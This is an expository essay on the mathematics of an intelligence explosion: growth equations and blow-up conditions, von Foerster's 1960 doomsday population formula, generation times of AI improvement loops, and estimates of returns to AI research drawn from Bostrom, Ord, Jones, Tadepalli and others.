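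In Bostrom's most dramatic model, recalcitrance falls in inverse proportion to intelligence. People have been doubling a system's intelligence every 18 months when the system starts contributing as much to its own design as they do. From then on, its contribution grows with its intelligence. Its intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, passes a thousandfold increase just before month 18, and becomes infinite in the equation at month 18.

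Bostrom suggests several ways recalcitrance could fall like that. Some are plausible but modest, such as letting a system read far more text or run on more hardware, and Thorstad objects that nothing in them implies a long period of explosive growth. Others, such as the hope that one clever software insight will be enough, come close to assuming the conclusion. Bostrom also makes a more interesting argument from history. If computing capacity doubled every 18 months under roughly constant effort, each extra unit of capacity must have taken less effort than the last.

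Thorstad answers that the effort was far from constant, because keeping up the pace of chip improvement took about 18 times as much research in 2014 as in 1971. This weakens Bostrom's assumption less than it appears to. Doubling every two years over those 43 years multiplies the number of transistors on a chip by about three million, and the number added each year grows by the same factor. Even with 18 times as much research, the effort per added transistor therefore fell to about 1/165,000 of its 1971 level. If intelligence rose in proportion to the number of transistors, Bostrom's assumption would be roughly right.

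Thorstad's stronger point is that intelligence did not grow exponentially. The best circuits had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. In chess, Go, protein folding and weather prediction, exponential increases in computing power produced, at best, linear gains in performance. If intelligence also grew linearly while effort rose 18-fold, then recalcitrance rose 18-fold, and the historical record is evidence against Bostrom's argument.

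But whether growth counts as a "steady addition" depends on the scale used to measure it. On the usual chess scale, a lead of 400 rating points means odds of about ten to one, and a lead of 800 means a hundred to one, so a player who gains the same number of points every year multiplies the odds every year. Chalmers had noted the general problem that for any measure on which intelligence explodes, there is almost certainly a rescaled one, perhaps logarithmic, on which it does not. He relies on intuition to choose among them, but intuition is little help in deciding whether a machine has improved by 10 per cent or by 5.

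Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* recasts Good's claim as a question about the returns on reinvested thinking, which suggests a way to examine the claim without a scale of intelligence. Suppose a laboratory wants to halve the compute needed for a given level of AI ability, and then halve it again, and the first halving lets its AI systems do twice as much useful research per month. If the second halving requires one and a half times as much research as the first, it takes three quarters of the time. If it requires three times as much, it takes one and a half times as long, even though the AI systems doing the research are better.

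## Exponential, faster than exponential, and infinite growth

Suppose the laboratory takes a year to halve the compute it needs, and each later halving takes three quarters as long as the one before. The second halving takes nine months, the third just under seven, and the hundredth about 14 millionths of a second. The total time is 1 + 0.75 + 0.5625 + … years, which is the same sum as in the microphone loop and comes to 1/(1 − 0.75), or 4 years. Infinitely many halvings would therefore fit into 4 years, after which the laboratory would need no computation at all. The arithmetic is correct even though the conclusion is absurd. If each halving instead takes one and a half times as long as the last, the halvings get further apart and go on forever.

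### One equation for several kinds of growth

Many recent models of AI improving AI start from an equation that economists use for technology in general:

dA/dt = kA^r

A is the modeller's chosen measure of ability, dA/dt is the speed at which it rises, and k sets the overall pace. The exponent r measures the strength of the feedback loop. It is an elasticity, meaning that a 1 per cent increase in A raises dA/dt by about r per cent.

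Dividing both sides by A gives the percentage growth rate, kA^(r−1). When r is below 1, this rate falls as A grows, so there is no runaway even though A never stops rising. (A grows linearly at r = 0 and eventually with the square of time at r = 0.5.) When r equals 1, the rate is constant, as in the savings account. When r is above 1, the rate rises with A, and the acceleration is self-sustaining as long as the outside inputs included in k stay fixed. r is about 1.4 for the laboratory whose halvings keep getting quicker and about 0.4 for the one whose halvings keep getting slower.

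To find out when growth with r above 1 reaches infinity, rearrange the equation as dt = dA/(kA^r) and add up the time spent on each small gain. Getting from a starting level A0 to a level A takes

t = (A0^(1−r) − A^(1−r)) / (k(r − 1))

Because 1 − r is negative, A^(1−r) shrinks towards zero as A grows. The whole climb to infinity therefore takes a finite time:

t* = A0^(1−r) / (k(r − 1))

With A0 and k both equal to 1, r = 2 gives t* = 1 and r = 1.5 gives t* = 2. The roboticist Hans Moravec (2003), in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, was surprised that just setting the exponent to 2 produced infinite growth in finite time, and then found that any exponent above 1 eventually does the same. An r of 1.001 puts the blow-up at t = 1,000, but A already exceeds 10^301 at t = 500, so any physical limit would have intervened long before then.

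Growth is called singular when its equation reaches infinity at a finite date. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects a real quantity to become infinite. Something missing from the equation has to take over before that date, but the equation may still describe the earlier years better than an exponential does.

### Acceleration without a blow-up date

In this equation, every r above 1 leads to infinity at a finite date. Ord shows that this result depends on the choice of equation, and that growth can be faster than exponential without doing so. Let the speed of improvement be any positive function f(A). A small gain dA then takes a time dA/f(A), so the climb from A0 to infinity takes the integral of 1/f(A) from A0 to infinity. Growth reaches infinity at a finite date only if that integral is finite, a requirement Ord calls the blow-up condition.

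If A grows at the rate f(A) = A², it takes 0.09 units of time to rise from 10 to 100, 0.0099 to rise from 100 to 10,000, and about 0.0001 to rise from 10,000 to 100 million. It goes from 10 to infinity in 0.1 units. If instead f(A) = A log A, with natural logarithms and a starting value A0 above 1, the logarithm of A grows exponentially and doubles every 0.69 units. Doubling the logarithm squares A, so each of the same three rises takes 0.69 units, and infinitely many of them take forever. A at time t is A0 raised to the power e^t. This is double exponential growth, which eventually overtakes every exponential but stays finite at every time.

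The table starts each kind of growth at 1. Its third row uses Moravec's version, A(1 + log A), because plain A log A would stay at 1.

| Speed of improvement | t = 0.5 | t = 0.9 | t = 1.5 | t = 1.9 | Reaches infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A^0.5 | 1.56 | 2.10 | 3.06 | 3.80 | Never |
| A | 1.65 | 2.46 | 4.48 | 6.69 | Never |
| A(1 + log A) | 1.91 | 4.30 | 32.5 | 295 | Never |
| A^1.5 | 1.78 | 3.31 | 16 | 400 | At t = 2 |
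| A² | 2 | 10 | – | – | At t = 1 |

At t = 1.5, the double exponential is twice as high as the A^1.5 curve, even though the A^1.5 curve reaches infinity at t = 2. Under singular growth, A can even stay small until just before it becomes infinite. If f(A) = e^A, A starts at zero and time is measured in years, A reaches infinity after exactly one year, but one second earlier it is only about 17.

In *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), the inventor Ray Kurzweil argued that technology's history already shows double exponential growth. In a 2005 appendix, *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, he put the doubling time of computing power at three years early in the twentieth century, two years in the middle and one year by the time of writing. He derived the pattern in two ways.

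In the first derivation, knowledge of how to build computers grows at a rate proportional to computing power multiplied by the resources that people devote to computing. Kurzweil has those resources grow exponentially on a fixed schedule, and they supply all of the acceleration. If they were constant, the equation would give a plain exponential, which is runaway growth but not self-sustaining acceleration. The equation leaves out Kurzweil's claim that technology drives the economy's growth.

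The second derivation needs no external driver of growth. Kurzweil argues that the value of a network of n users to each user grows with log n, so the value of the whole network is proportional to n log n, and he adds a term of that form to his equation for the growth of knowledge. Ord finds a similar case plausible, in which each AI researcher's productivity rises with the logarithm of the number of AI researchers because they learn a little from one another. This gain is small enough that duplicated work, or ideas getting harder to find, could easily cancel it.

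Kurzweil preferred this form to powers above 1 because he found infinite knowledge hard to imagine in a world with finite matter and energy. That is a weak reason, since a double exponential also outgrows any finite supply, even though it never becomes infinite at a particular date. It does grow much more slowly in the medium term. Kurzweil expected one cent to buy the computing capacity of a human brain around 2037, and $1,000 to buy that of ten billion brains around 2049. Those dates imply that computing capacity per dollar doubles roughly every nine months, not much faster than the yearly doubling he saw in 2005.

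Ord imagines an AI measure, A, that grows by 10 per cent in one month, 20 per cent in the next and 30 per cent in the one after. If the monthly rate keeps rising by ten points, A follows the curve e^(0.05t²), where t is in months, and never reaches infinity. Someone who knew only the equation with r would wrongly infer singular growth from those three figures. Still, compounded month by month, the pattern multiplies A by about 310 in a year and 81 million in two.

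The strength of the loop stays above 1 throughout Ord's example but sinks towards 1, and the blow-up depends on how slowly it sinks. For A log A the strength is 1 + 1/log A, and there is no blow-up. For A(log A)² it is 1 + 2/log A, and there is one. When A has reached a million, those strengths are 1.07 and 1.14, and measurements of AI progress are far too rough to separate them. Even perfect measurements would cover only the levels reached so far, while the blow-up condition depends on all the levels above them. Ord therefore treats a measured strength above 1 as real but limited evidence that a blow-up is coming. (Improvements also arrive in steps that take time, which makes singular growth harder still.)

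### A formula that reached infinity in November 2026

One well-known equation of this kind has already reached its date. In November 1960, Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, who worked in electrical engineering at the University of Illinois, published a formula for world population in the journal *Science*. They had fitted it to 24 estimates running from the time of Christ to 1958:

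Population = 179 billion / (2026.87 − year)^0.99

The denominator reaches zero on Friday 13 November 2026. Because the exponent is almost 1, population doubles whenever the remaining time halves. *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026* (Shendruk, 2026) gives the doubling times this implies: about 30 years in 1960, five years by 2016 and six months by the end of 2025. *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* (Willms) gives the underlying model as dN/dt = aN^(1+k), with k close to 1, so it is close to the r = 2 case.

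The three engineers chose this formula because people communicate and cooperate, so a larger population might make life safer and grow faster, whereas crowding slows the growth of most animal populations. The formula typically missed the population estimates by about 7 per cent. They also calculated that Charlemagne, with the population data he could have had, would have predicted the date to within 300 years, and Napoleon to within 30.

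They gave their date a margin of five and a half years either way, which was too narrow because it allowed for scatter around one assumed curve but not for the curve being wrong. The blog post *End of the world in 2026?* points out that a curve with a somewhat larger exponent that blows up around 2100 also fits the data reasonably well.

For three decades, the world's population was larger than the formula predicted. In 1987 Stuart Umpleby published a paper in *Science* called *World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule*, and Willms finds that this was still true in 1994. The table compares the formula with the population figures that the economist Michael Kremer collected in *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993). Growth is the average yearly rate over the following ten years.

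| Year | Formula (billions) | Actual (billions) | Formula's growth | Actual growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1940 | 2.15 | 2.21 | 1.2% | 1.3% |
| 1950 | 2.43 | 2.52 | 1.4% | 1.8% |
| 1960 | 2.79 | 3.02 | 1.6% | 2.0% |
| 1970 | 3.28 | 3.69 | 1.9% | 1.9% |
| 1980 | 3.97 | 4.45 | 2.4% | 1.8% |
| 1990 | 5.03 | 5.33 | 3.1% | – |

The percentage growth rate peaked in the 1960s, just as the paper came out, and by the 1980s it was well below what the formula required. But the population had started out larger than the formula predicted, so it didn't fall behind the prediction until the 1990s. Judged by population size alone, the formula would have seemed to work for some twenty years after the acceleration had stopped. For the start of 2026, the formula gave about 205 billion people. According to TechSpot's *A 1960 paper said human population would go infinite next month* (2026), there were about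 8.3 billion that October.

Kremer offers an explanation of both the long acceleration and its end. An invention costs the same to make however many people go on to use it, and in Kremer's simplest model everyone has the same chance of inventing something. Twice as many people therefore improve technology at twice the percentage rate. Kremer also assumes that, for most of history, better technology produced more people rather than richer ones, because population grew until income per person was back at its old level. Putting the two assumptions together gives

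dp/dt = gp² / (1 − α)

where p is population, g is each person's research productivity and 1 − α is land's share of output. In Kremer's data, which go back a million years, each extra billion people went with about half a percentage point more growth a year.

Rising seas cut several regions off from one another around 10,000 BC, which provides a separate test. If more people produce more ideas, the larger regions should have advanced faster. By 1500 the Old World had about 4.9 people per square kilometre, the Americas 0.36 and mainland Australia 0.026. Tasmania lacked many of the mainland's tools, and the people of tiny Flinders Island had died out. Kremer calculates that the probability of the five regions' technology ranking in order of size by chance is 1 in 120. This is suggestive, but the regions differ in many ways besides size, and Kremer's model predicts less than a sixth of the estimated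 population density for the Americas.

In Kremer's account, the acceleration ended because people can multiply only so fast. Technology eventually grew faster than population, incomes rose, and richer parents had fewer children. Without that change, Kremer notes, the equation would produce an infinite population in finite time. *End of the world in 2026?* instead attributes the formula's failure to its lack of a resource limit. Kremer's explanation fits the timing better, since growth slowed while people were getting richer.

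Income probably doesn't fully explain the fall in fertility. In *Humanity Is No Longer Replacing Itself, and No Market Will Fix It*, Fernández-Villaverde (2026) reports that the fall has been concentrated in low- and middle-income countries, and attributes it to modern life making childlessness cheap and a third child more expensive.

The curve's failure would not have surprised the engineers. Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation*, describes von Foerster's paper as tongue-in-cheek and says that he expected some form of negative feedback to hold population down. The paper estimated that a stable population would require cutting the birth rate by about half, and Shendruk reports that the birth rate has since roughly halved.

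In the population loop, people produced ideas and ideas produced people. The second link failed because people had fewer children as they got richer. In an AI version of the loop, copies of a program take the place of children. Growing wealth would not reduce copying in the same way, but running more copies would still require more chips.

### Infinity on one scale, 100 per cent on another

Unlike population, AI ability has no obvious unit, so the value of r depends on the unit chosen, and so does whether the growth counts as a runaway. Ord's example is the Elo chess scale mentioned earlier, which is logarithmic. If a chess program's odds against a fixed opponent double every year, its odds grow exponentially and r is 1. Its Elo rating rises by a steady 120 points a year, which is linear growth with an r of 0.

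Taking the logarithm of a quantity does not change the date at which it goes to infinity. Ord calls two measures "similar" if one growing without bound means that the other does too. If one of two similar measures shows singular growth, so does the other. But one can grow faster than exponentially while the other does not, since the logarithm of a double exponential is only an exponential.

Some pairs of measures are not similar, and in those cases growth to infinity can be an effect of the scale. If an AI assistant makes ten mistakes in every 100 hours of work, and its developers eliminate two of the original ten each year, the number of mistakes falls in a straight line and reaches zero in year five. Engineers often prefer to quote the mean time between failures, which goes from 10 hours to 12.5, 16.7, 25 and 50, and then to infinity. This is exactly the r = 2 curve, even though the developers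 eliminate mistakes at a constant rate. In Ord's version, the mean time between failures goes to infinity when the percentage of correct answers reaches 100.

The same caution applies to one of the most widely used measures of AI progress, the time horizon published by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. The time horizon is the length of task that a system completes about half the time, where length is how long a skilled person would need. Ord describes its recent growth as exponential or perhaps faster, and compares the horizon to a mean time between failures. An infinite horizon would mean perfect reliability, at any length, on the kinds of computer task in METR's collection. A system could achieve that and still be poor at learning on the job or at original work. The longest tasks in the current collection take a person 16 hours, and METR says that the collection cannot measure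 horizons beyond that. A time horizon that curves upwards is therefore weak evidence on its own that AI's contribution to its own development is accelerating.

Algorithmic efficiency suits the growth equation better because it feeds directly into research. But Ord notes that a model built on efficiency describes a "labour explosion" rather than an intelligence explosion. Infinite efficiency would provide unlimited researchers as able as the present ones. If current training methods work well only where a computer can check the answers, these researchers might still do badly at questions whose answers a computer can't check.

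## How long one turn of the loop takes

Engineers have to design, build and test a new chip or model before it can help with the next one, so improvements arrive in steps. Continuous growth equations instead assume that every improvement starts to speed up research as soon as it exists. The length of one turn of the loop, called the generation time, largely determines whether growth can reach infinity at a finite date.

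### Researchers that run on the chips they improve

In *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff (1985) asked what would happen once AI systems did much of the work of making computers cheaper and faster. Ord describes the simplest form of the model, in which the first doubling of computing speed takes two years. The artificial researchers then run on the new chips and work twice as fast, so the second doubling takes one year. The third takes six months, and so on. The doubling times add up to 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years, by which time the speed is infinite.

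Solomonoff's own version assumes slower progress and includes money. Human computer scientists keep working, and a yearly budget buys artificial ones to join them. The cost of computing halves every four years while the humans work alone, and every two years once the artificial scientists match their capacity. If a year's budget buys a tenth of the human community's capacity at the starting price, the equations reach infinity after about 11 years. With ten times that budget the wait is about four and a half years, and with a tenth of it about 21, so a hundredfold difference in spending changes the wait less than fivefold.

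Solomonoff took the infinity as a sign that the equations would stop applying, and predicted only that the scientific community's effective size would grow at least a hundredfold in those 11 years. He thought the critical assumption was that computing costs would keep falling. Until then, that had required a series of radically new technologies, from vacuum tubes to integrated circuits.

Each doubling may not have to take half as long as the one before. In *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, Moravec (1999) first assumed that each new piece of knowledge multiplies the speed of computers, then judged this too optimistic because new knowledge often makes old knowledge obsolete. Under weaker assumptions, growth was still singular if speed rose with the square of knowledge, but only exponential if speed rose in direct proportion to it. His later *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's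 Technological Singularity* showed that growth becomes singular once speed rises even barely faster than in direct proportion to knowledge.

Ord restates this result for successive generations of machines. Suppose the first generation takes two years to produce its successor, and the nth generation works n times as fast as the first. The turns then take 2, 1, ⅔, ½ … years. Their total grows without limit, but very slowly: more than 12,000 turns fit into the first 20 years and about 270 million into the first 40. If the nth generation works n² times as fast, infinitely many turns fit into 3.3 years. Speed has to grow only slightly faster than n for infinitely many turns to fit into a finite time. The threshold is the same as in the continuous equations, with n log n too slow and n(log n)² fast enough.

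### Growth in steps

Solomonoff and Moravec both wrote equations in which progress is smooth. Ord treats it as a staircase. Each turn of the loop takes some time and then adds some gain to the system's ability, A, and both the time and the gain can differ from turn to turn. Write Tₙ for the time that the nth turn takes and ΔAₙ for the gain it delivers. Ord's theorem is

A(t) grows to infinity at a finite date ⇔ ΣTₙ is finite and ΣΔAₙ is infinite

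where each sum runs over all the turns. In words, growth is singular if and only if the generation times add up to a finite total and the gains add up to an infinite one.

Singular growth requires the times to have a finite total and the gains to have no finite total. If the times have no finite total, only finitely many turns can finish before any given date, and each adds a finite amount, so ability is still finite on that date. If the gains have a finite total, ability can never exceed its starting level plus that total, however many turns there are.

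If both conditions hold, ability passes every level before a fixed date, so growth is singular. The gains have no finite total, so for any level of ability, some turn carries ability past it for good. That turn ends before the total time is up because more turns always follow it.

Ability can grow faster because each turn of the loop adds more or because each turn takes less time. The theorem implies that ability can reach infinity in a finite time only if the turns get shorter. Suppose every turn takes a year and adds A², starting from A = 1. The smooth equation dA/dt = A² reaches infinity at the end of the first year. With yearly turns, A is only 2 at that point, and in the following years it climbs to 6, 42, 1,806 and about 3.3 million. After ten years A has 209 digits but is still finite.

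The same example shows why Ord warns against using doubling time in place of generation time. Averaged over each turn, the doubling time of A falls from a year at the start to about five weeks in the fifth year and about one day in the tenth, and it keeps falling towards zero. But the generation time remains one year, so A stays finite at every date.

Ord contrasts two processes to show how little the size of the gains can matter. In the first, the nth turn takes 1/n of a year and multiplies A by 2^A. From a start of 1, A goes to 2, 8 and 2,048, and after the fourth turn, just over two years in, it has 620 digits. A never becomes infinite, because the total time, 1 + ½ + ⅓ + … years, has no limit. In the second process, the nth turn takes 1/n^1.01 years and adds only 1/n to A. The gains have no finite total, but the times add up to about 100.6 years, so A reaches infinity by then.

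For almost all of that century, though, the second process grows far more slowly. Its total gain is about 69 after 50 years and about 516 after 100, and the first process passes both figures in under two years.

### When the turns stop getting shorter

Ord thinks it very unlikely that real generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero, since each kind of improvement seems to need some minimum time. Suppose the first turn takes 24 months and each later one takes half as long as the last, down to a minimum of 1.5 months. The first five turns take 24 + 12 + 6 + 3 + 1.5 = 46.5 months, and after that there are eight turns a year. Only six turns have finished by month 48, whereas infinitely many would have finished by then without the minimum.

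If every turn adds the same fixed amount, growth from then on follows a straight line, 16 times as steep as during the first turn. If every turn adds 10 per cent, growth becomes exponential. Ability rises at about 5 per cent a year during the first turn and at about 114 per cent a year once the turns stop shortening, so that it doubles every 11 months. That is a runaway, but its percentage rate no longer increases. At month 48 the system is 77 per cent better than it was at the start, whereas without the floor it would be infinitely better. (Growth can still accelerate after the generation time stops falling if the percentage gain per turn keeps rising, as in the A² example.)

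A fixed delay also prevents singular growth in smooth equations. Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, studied a model in which a better AI system joins the research effort only after a set deployment time. If that time is three months, the systems that will do the research over the next three months already exist, and they can achieve only a finite amount in that period. The same is true of every later three-month period, so ability is finite at every date. The result holds for any fixed delay, however short, and any strength of feedback.

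With one set of published estimates for the returns to AI research, their model reaches infinity in about 17 months if there is no delay. With a three-month delay, growth is instead double exponential, and the logarithm of ability eventually doubles about every 6.4 months. At that rate, a system 1,000 times as able as the original would be a million times as able about half a year later, so removing the infinity is not very reassuring by itself. The proof also assumes that gains have no faster route back into research, so it does not cover a system with a second, instantaneous feedback channel.

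Burtsev finds that more researchers or chips can speed up a self-amplifying loop at first, but the delay in feedback eventually limits how fast the loop can grow. Suppose the feedback is twice as strong as it needs to be to offset the growing difficulty of research, and takes half a year to return. The effect of a small improvement can then double at most once every half-year, however much research the laboratory does in the meantime.

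### Fast loops and slow loops

AI development contains several loops, and by Ord's estimates a single turn can take anything from seconds to decades.

| What AI improves | Time for one turn | What a turn can change |
|---|---|---|
| Chip-making equipment | Decades for a successor to today's most advanced machines | The computing power that any chip can offer |
| Chip design | Years, including manufacture | How well chips use the existing manufacturing process |
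| Pretraining | Months | The general abilities of a new model |
| Fine-tuning | Days to months, depending on the size of the run | The skills and behaviour of an existing model |
| Software around the model | Seconds | How a model uses its instructions, tools and notes |

The fastest loop, which also changes the least, is an AI agent rewriting its own scaffold. The scaffold is the software around a model that controls what input the model gets, which tools it can use and what happens to its answers. An agent could rewrite it thousands of times a day, but Ord expects the agent to make some improvements and then stall, because the model stays the same. If the best possible scaffold would make a model 50 per cent more productive, the agent might get most of that gain in an afternoon, and further rewrites would add almost nothing until somebody trained a better model.

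At the other end of the table, better chip-making equipment would benefit every model that runs on the resulting chips, but it takes so long to develop that software goes through many generations first. A company can put a better AI system to work on research almost immediately, while better hardware usually takes years of manufacturing and construction. This difference is one reason *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) concentrates on software.

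Training is the main delay left in the software loop. Chan and colleagues say current training runs can last three months or more, and describe two ways to reduce the delay. A developer can keep improving one model through fine-tuning and better tools instead of training a new one from scratch, or can find training methods that reach the same ability with less computation. The researchers consider it unclear how far either approach can be taken, and know of no direct evidence on how much such delays would slow progress.

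More efficient training shortens a generation only if the developer uses it to save time. If a new method halves the computation a model needs, its developer can train an equally good model in half the time, or spend the same time on a better one. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026), a survey of research on recursive self-improvement, likewise cautions that a larger gain in one generation need not make the next arrive sooner, and that the increasing resources needed to check new systems could slow the process.

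Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson (2025) considered a loop that shortens the delay directly, in which each AI system makes its successor a little quicker to train. If this could continue indefinitely and the speed gains passed Moravec's threshold, growth would be singular. Eth and Davidson do not suggest that it could continue indefinitely, and Ord expects training time to reach a floor. One likely reason is that training adjusts a model's weights in a long series of small steps, each starting from the result of the last. Extra chips can speed up each step but cannot run all the steps at once.

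A fast loop can still help a slow one. Better scaffolds might let AI agents find a more efficient training method, for example, and the resulting model could then help design chips. But these contributions shorten a slow loop only by speeding up its research. If a turn consists of ten months of research and two months of manufacturing, infinitely fast researchers would cut it from twelve months to two.

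### The phases of an explosion

Putting the two limits together, one on generation time and one on ability itself, Ord sketches how an intelligence explosion might unfold if each turn improved the system by a constant percentage:

- In phase 0, human researchers drive progress, and ability grows exponentially.
- In phase 1, AI takes over more of the work, and the generation time falls towards machine speed. The percentage growth rate climbs, so growth is faster than exponential.
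- In phase 2, the generation time has stopped falling. Growth is exponential again, but much faster than in phase 0.
- In phase 3, ability approaches a ceiling, and the curve flattens into an S-shape.

The example with the 1.5-month floor completes phase 1 in 46.5 months. An observer who had recorded turns of 24, 12, 6, 3 and 1.5 months might reasonably extend the pattern and predict infinitely many turns by month 48. That prediction would be wrong, despite the accurate record, because the floor keeps the sixth turn at 1.5 months rather than 0.75.

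People can just as easily mistake faster-than-exponential growth for exponential growth. In one of Moravec's 1999 equations, computers do all the research, and their speed is inversely proportional to the time left before that speed becomes infinite. Moravec remarked that part of this curve could look like an ordinary exponential.

Ord warns that, as with the blow-up condition, a finite record is not enough to determine whether growth is singular without strong assumptions about later turns. Changing the length of even the first million turns changes the total time by only a finite amount. Evidence about how much further each generation time can fall is therefore useful alongside the growth figures, and Ord suggests that AI companies might have to report their generation times.

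It can take a long time to establish that growth is accelerating. Li and colleagues imagine an observer who sees exactly when each new research idea arrives and must decide whether ideas are coming at a steady rate or ever faster, with at most a 5 per cent chance of error either way. They use a version of their model without a deployment delay, in which the accelerating process reaches infinity. If each idea makes AI 1 per cent better, the observer needs 130 ideas, which take about 6.6 months to arrive, leaving an average of ten months before the process reaches infinity. If each idea doubles AI's ability, the observer needs only nine ideas, but they take about 17 months to arrive, leaving an average of less than two months. The observer knows the starting rate and how strong the acceleration would be, whereas people watching real AI research would have to estimate both.

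## Whether research returns are high enough to sustain acceleration

A feedback loop in AI research accelerates only if better AI adds to research faster than research gets harder. In 1995 the economist Charles Jones published an equation for technological progress that has an exponent for each of these effects. Most estimates of whether AI could sustain an acceleration start from this equation.

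### Jones's equation with AI researchers

dA/dt = δL^λ A^(1−β)

A is the level of technology, L is the number of researchers, and δ sets how productive each one is. The exponent λ, which is at most 1, accounts for researchers repeating each other's work. If λ is 0.75, doubling the number of researchers makes progress only 1.68 times as fast. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Dividing the equation by A gives a percentage growth rate of δL^λ/A^β. If β is 0.5 and the number of researchers stays the same, each doubling of A cuts the growth rate to 71 per cent of its previous value.

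If β is positive, a fixed research staff cannot keep technology growing at a steady percentage rate. The staff has to grow too, and technology's growth rate then settles at λ/β times the staff's growth rate. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses a λ of 0.75 and a β of 2.4 for the whole economy between 1930 and 2015. Research effort grew by about 4 per cent a year then, which gives productivity growth of 1.25 per cent a year.

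Software can join the research staff, and that changes the result. Let A be algorithmic efficiency and C the compute available for running AI researchers. Their number is then L = CA, and the equation becomes

dA/dt = δC^λ A^(1+λ−β)

With C fixed, this is the growth equation from earlier, and its exponent, 1 + λ − β, is the strength of the loop. The exponent is above 1 when λ is greater than β, or in other words when λ/β is above 1. Researchers usually quote that ratio, the return to research. (Many papers call it r, the letter used above for the exponent itself. The two numbers cross 1 together but otherwise differ.)

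Suppose λ is 0.75 and β is 0.5, which gives a return of 1.5. Each doubling of efficiency then takes 84 per cent as long as the one before. If the first takes a year, the next three take about 10, 8.5 and 7 months, and efficiency becomes infinite in the equation after 6.3 years. With the whole economy's β of 2.4, the return is only 0.31, and each doubling takes 3.1 times as long as the last. If the first takes a year, the second takes about three years and the third nearly ten.

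Automation could also cause a single jump in the research staff, which would speed up progress whether or not the return is above 1. Chan and colleagues estimate that one leading developer's compute could run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, once AI systems reach expert level at about today's running costs. Leading companies employ thousands. With a λ of 0.75, even a more cautious tenfold jump would immediately make progress 5.6 times as fast. At the whole economy's β, growth would return to its old percentage rate before efficiency tripled. But if the return is 0.83, which is still too low for self-sustaining acceleration, efficiency would rise more than 70,000-fold before growth slowed to its old rate.

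L = CA treats better AI only as more AI, so the model describes what Ord calls a labour explosion. He regards the model as something of a lower bound, since AI systems could also work on making themselves more intelligent, and the best strategy presumably combines the two. Tadepalli (2026) is less optimistic in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*. If quantity can always replace quality, some number of first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli finds that implausible. If some research needs more capable AI rather than more copies, a labour explosion produces less progress than the equation implies.

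### Estimates from past research

Nobody can observe λ and β directly, but their ratio, the return to research, can be calculated when technology has been improving at a steady percentage rate. It equals that rate divided by the growth rate of research effort, with both expressed as logarithmic growth rates. If efficiency and research effort both triple every year, the return is 1.

Nicholas Bloom and colleagues (2020) applied this kind of reasoning to older industries and found that ideas were getting harder to find in every one. For the whole economy, they estimated β at 3.1, assuming no duplicated effort, which means research effort had to double about three times for productivity to double once.

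The return can stay above 1 even when ideas get harder to find. Chip research rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014, or about 4.2 doublings, while the number of transistors on a chip doubled about 21.5 times, a return of about 5. Chip progress did not become self-accelerating because more transistors did not supply more chip engineers. Solomonoff's model shows what could happen if the researchers themselves ran on the chips.

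For software, the estimates fall on both sides of 1. Tadepalli collects figures from Ege Erdil and colleagues (2024), Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden (2025), Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill (2025), and Eth and Davidson's Forethought report, *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025).

| Source | Field studied | Return to research | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
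| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Eth and Davidson | Several areas of software | – | 1–4 |
| Tadepalli | Running costs of AI models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

Eth and Davidson concluded that feedback could overcome diminishing returns. Chan and colleagues applied Ho and Whitfill's central estimates of research returns to a scenario in which AI does all the research. They calculated that the pace of progress would rise tenfold in about a year and a half if returns stayed at those levels and nothing else held progress back.

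Most of the ranges include 1, so the data cannot establish whether returns to AI research are above or below that threshold. Tadepalli's estimate, for example, divides the rate at which the compute needed to reach a fixed score falls, about 2.5-fold a year, by the growth of research staff, about 2.4-fold a year. The uncertainty comes from the first figure, which could plausibly be anywhere from 1.5-fold to 7.5-fold.

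Tadepalli adds a second condition to address the problem of the students and Radford. AI has to take over new kinds of research task quickly enough, or the tasks that only people can do will limit the pace of research. To estimate this, Tadepalli combines the growth of METR's time horizon with the lengths of the tasks in METR's collection, and calculates that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60 per cent of the remaining human work. This gives a second return, for capability, of 3.45. That is well above the required 1, but its range of 0.60 to 8.22 also includes 1.

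Both conditions held in 49 per cent of 200,000 simulations that drew each input at random from its plausible range. Tadepalli warns that this figure is not the probability of an intelligence explosion, because it depends on the ranges chosen for the inputs. The simulations are more useful for identifying which measurement matters most. Both conditions held in none of the simulations with the slowest fifth of efficiency progress, but in 85 per cent of those with the fastest fifth.

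All these estimates also assume that returns measured on human researchers apply to machines, but machines may duplicate one another's work more. Cunningham and colleagues describe an experiment in which AI agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. People who had worked on the same problem estimated that human labour cost about $2,500 for each 1 per cent gain in speed. The agents' first improvements were cheap, but their results hardly improved after they had spent a few thousand dollars per run. The agents' results come from a single run on one narrow task, so they are weak evidence about AI research in general.

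*Lossy self-improvement* claims more broadly that repetition increases as a developer devotes more agents and compute to a problem. More repetition means a lower λ in Jones's equation. In the case above with a return of 1.5, halving λ to 0.375 would cut the return to 0.75 and turn the acceleration into a slowdown.

### Yudkowsky's case for better minds

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Yudkowsky had objected to this use of history. He argued that the record of human science comes from brains that stayed the same while the problems got harder, so it may be a poor guide to research by minds that improve as they go.

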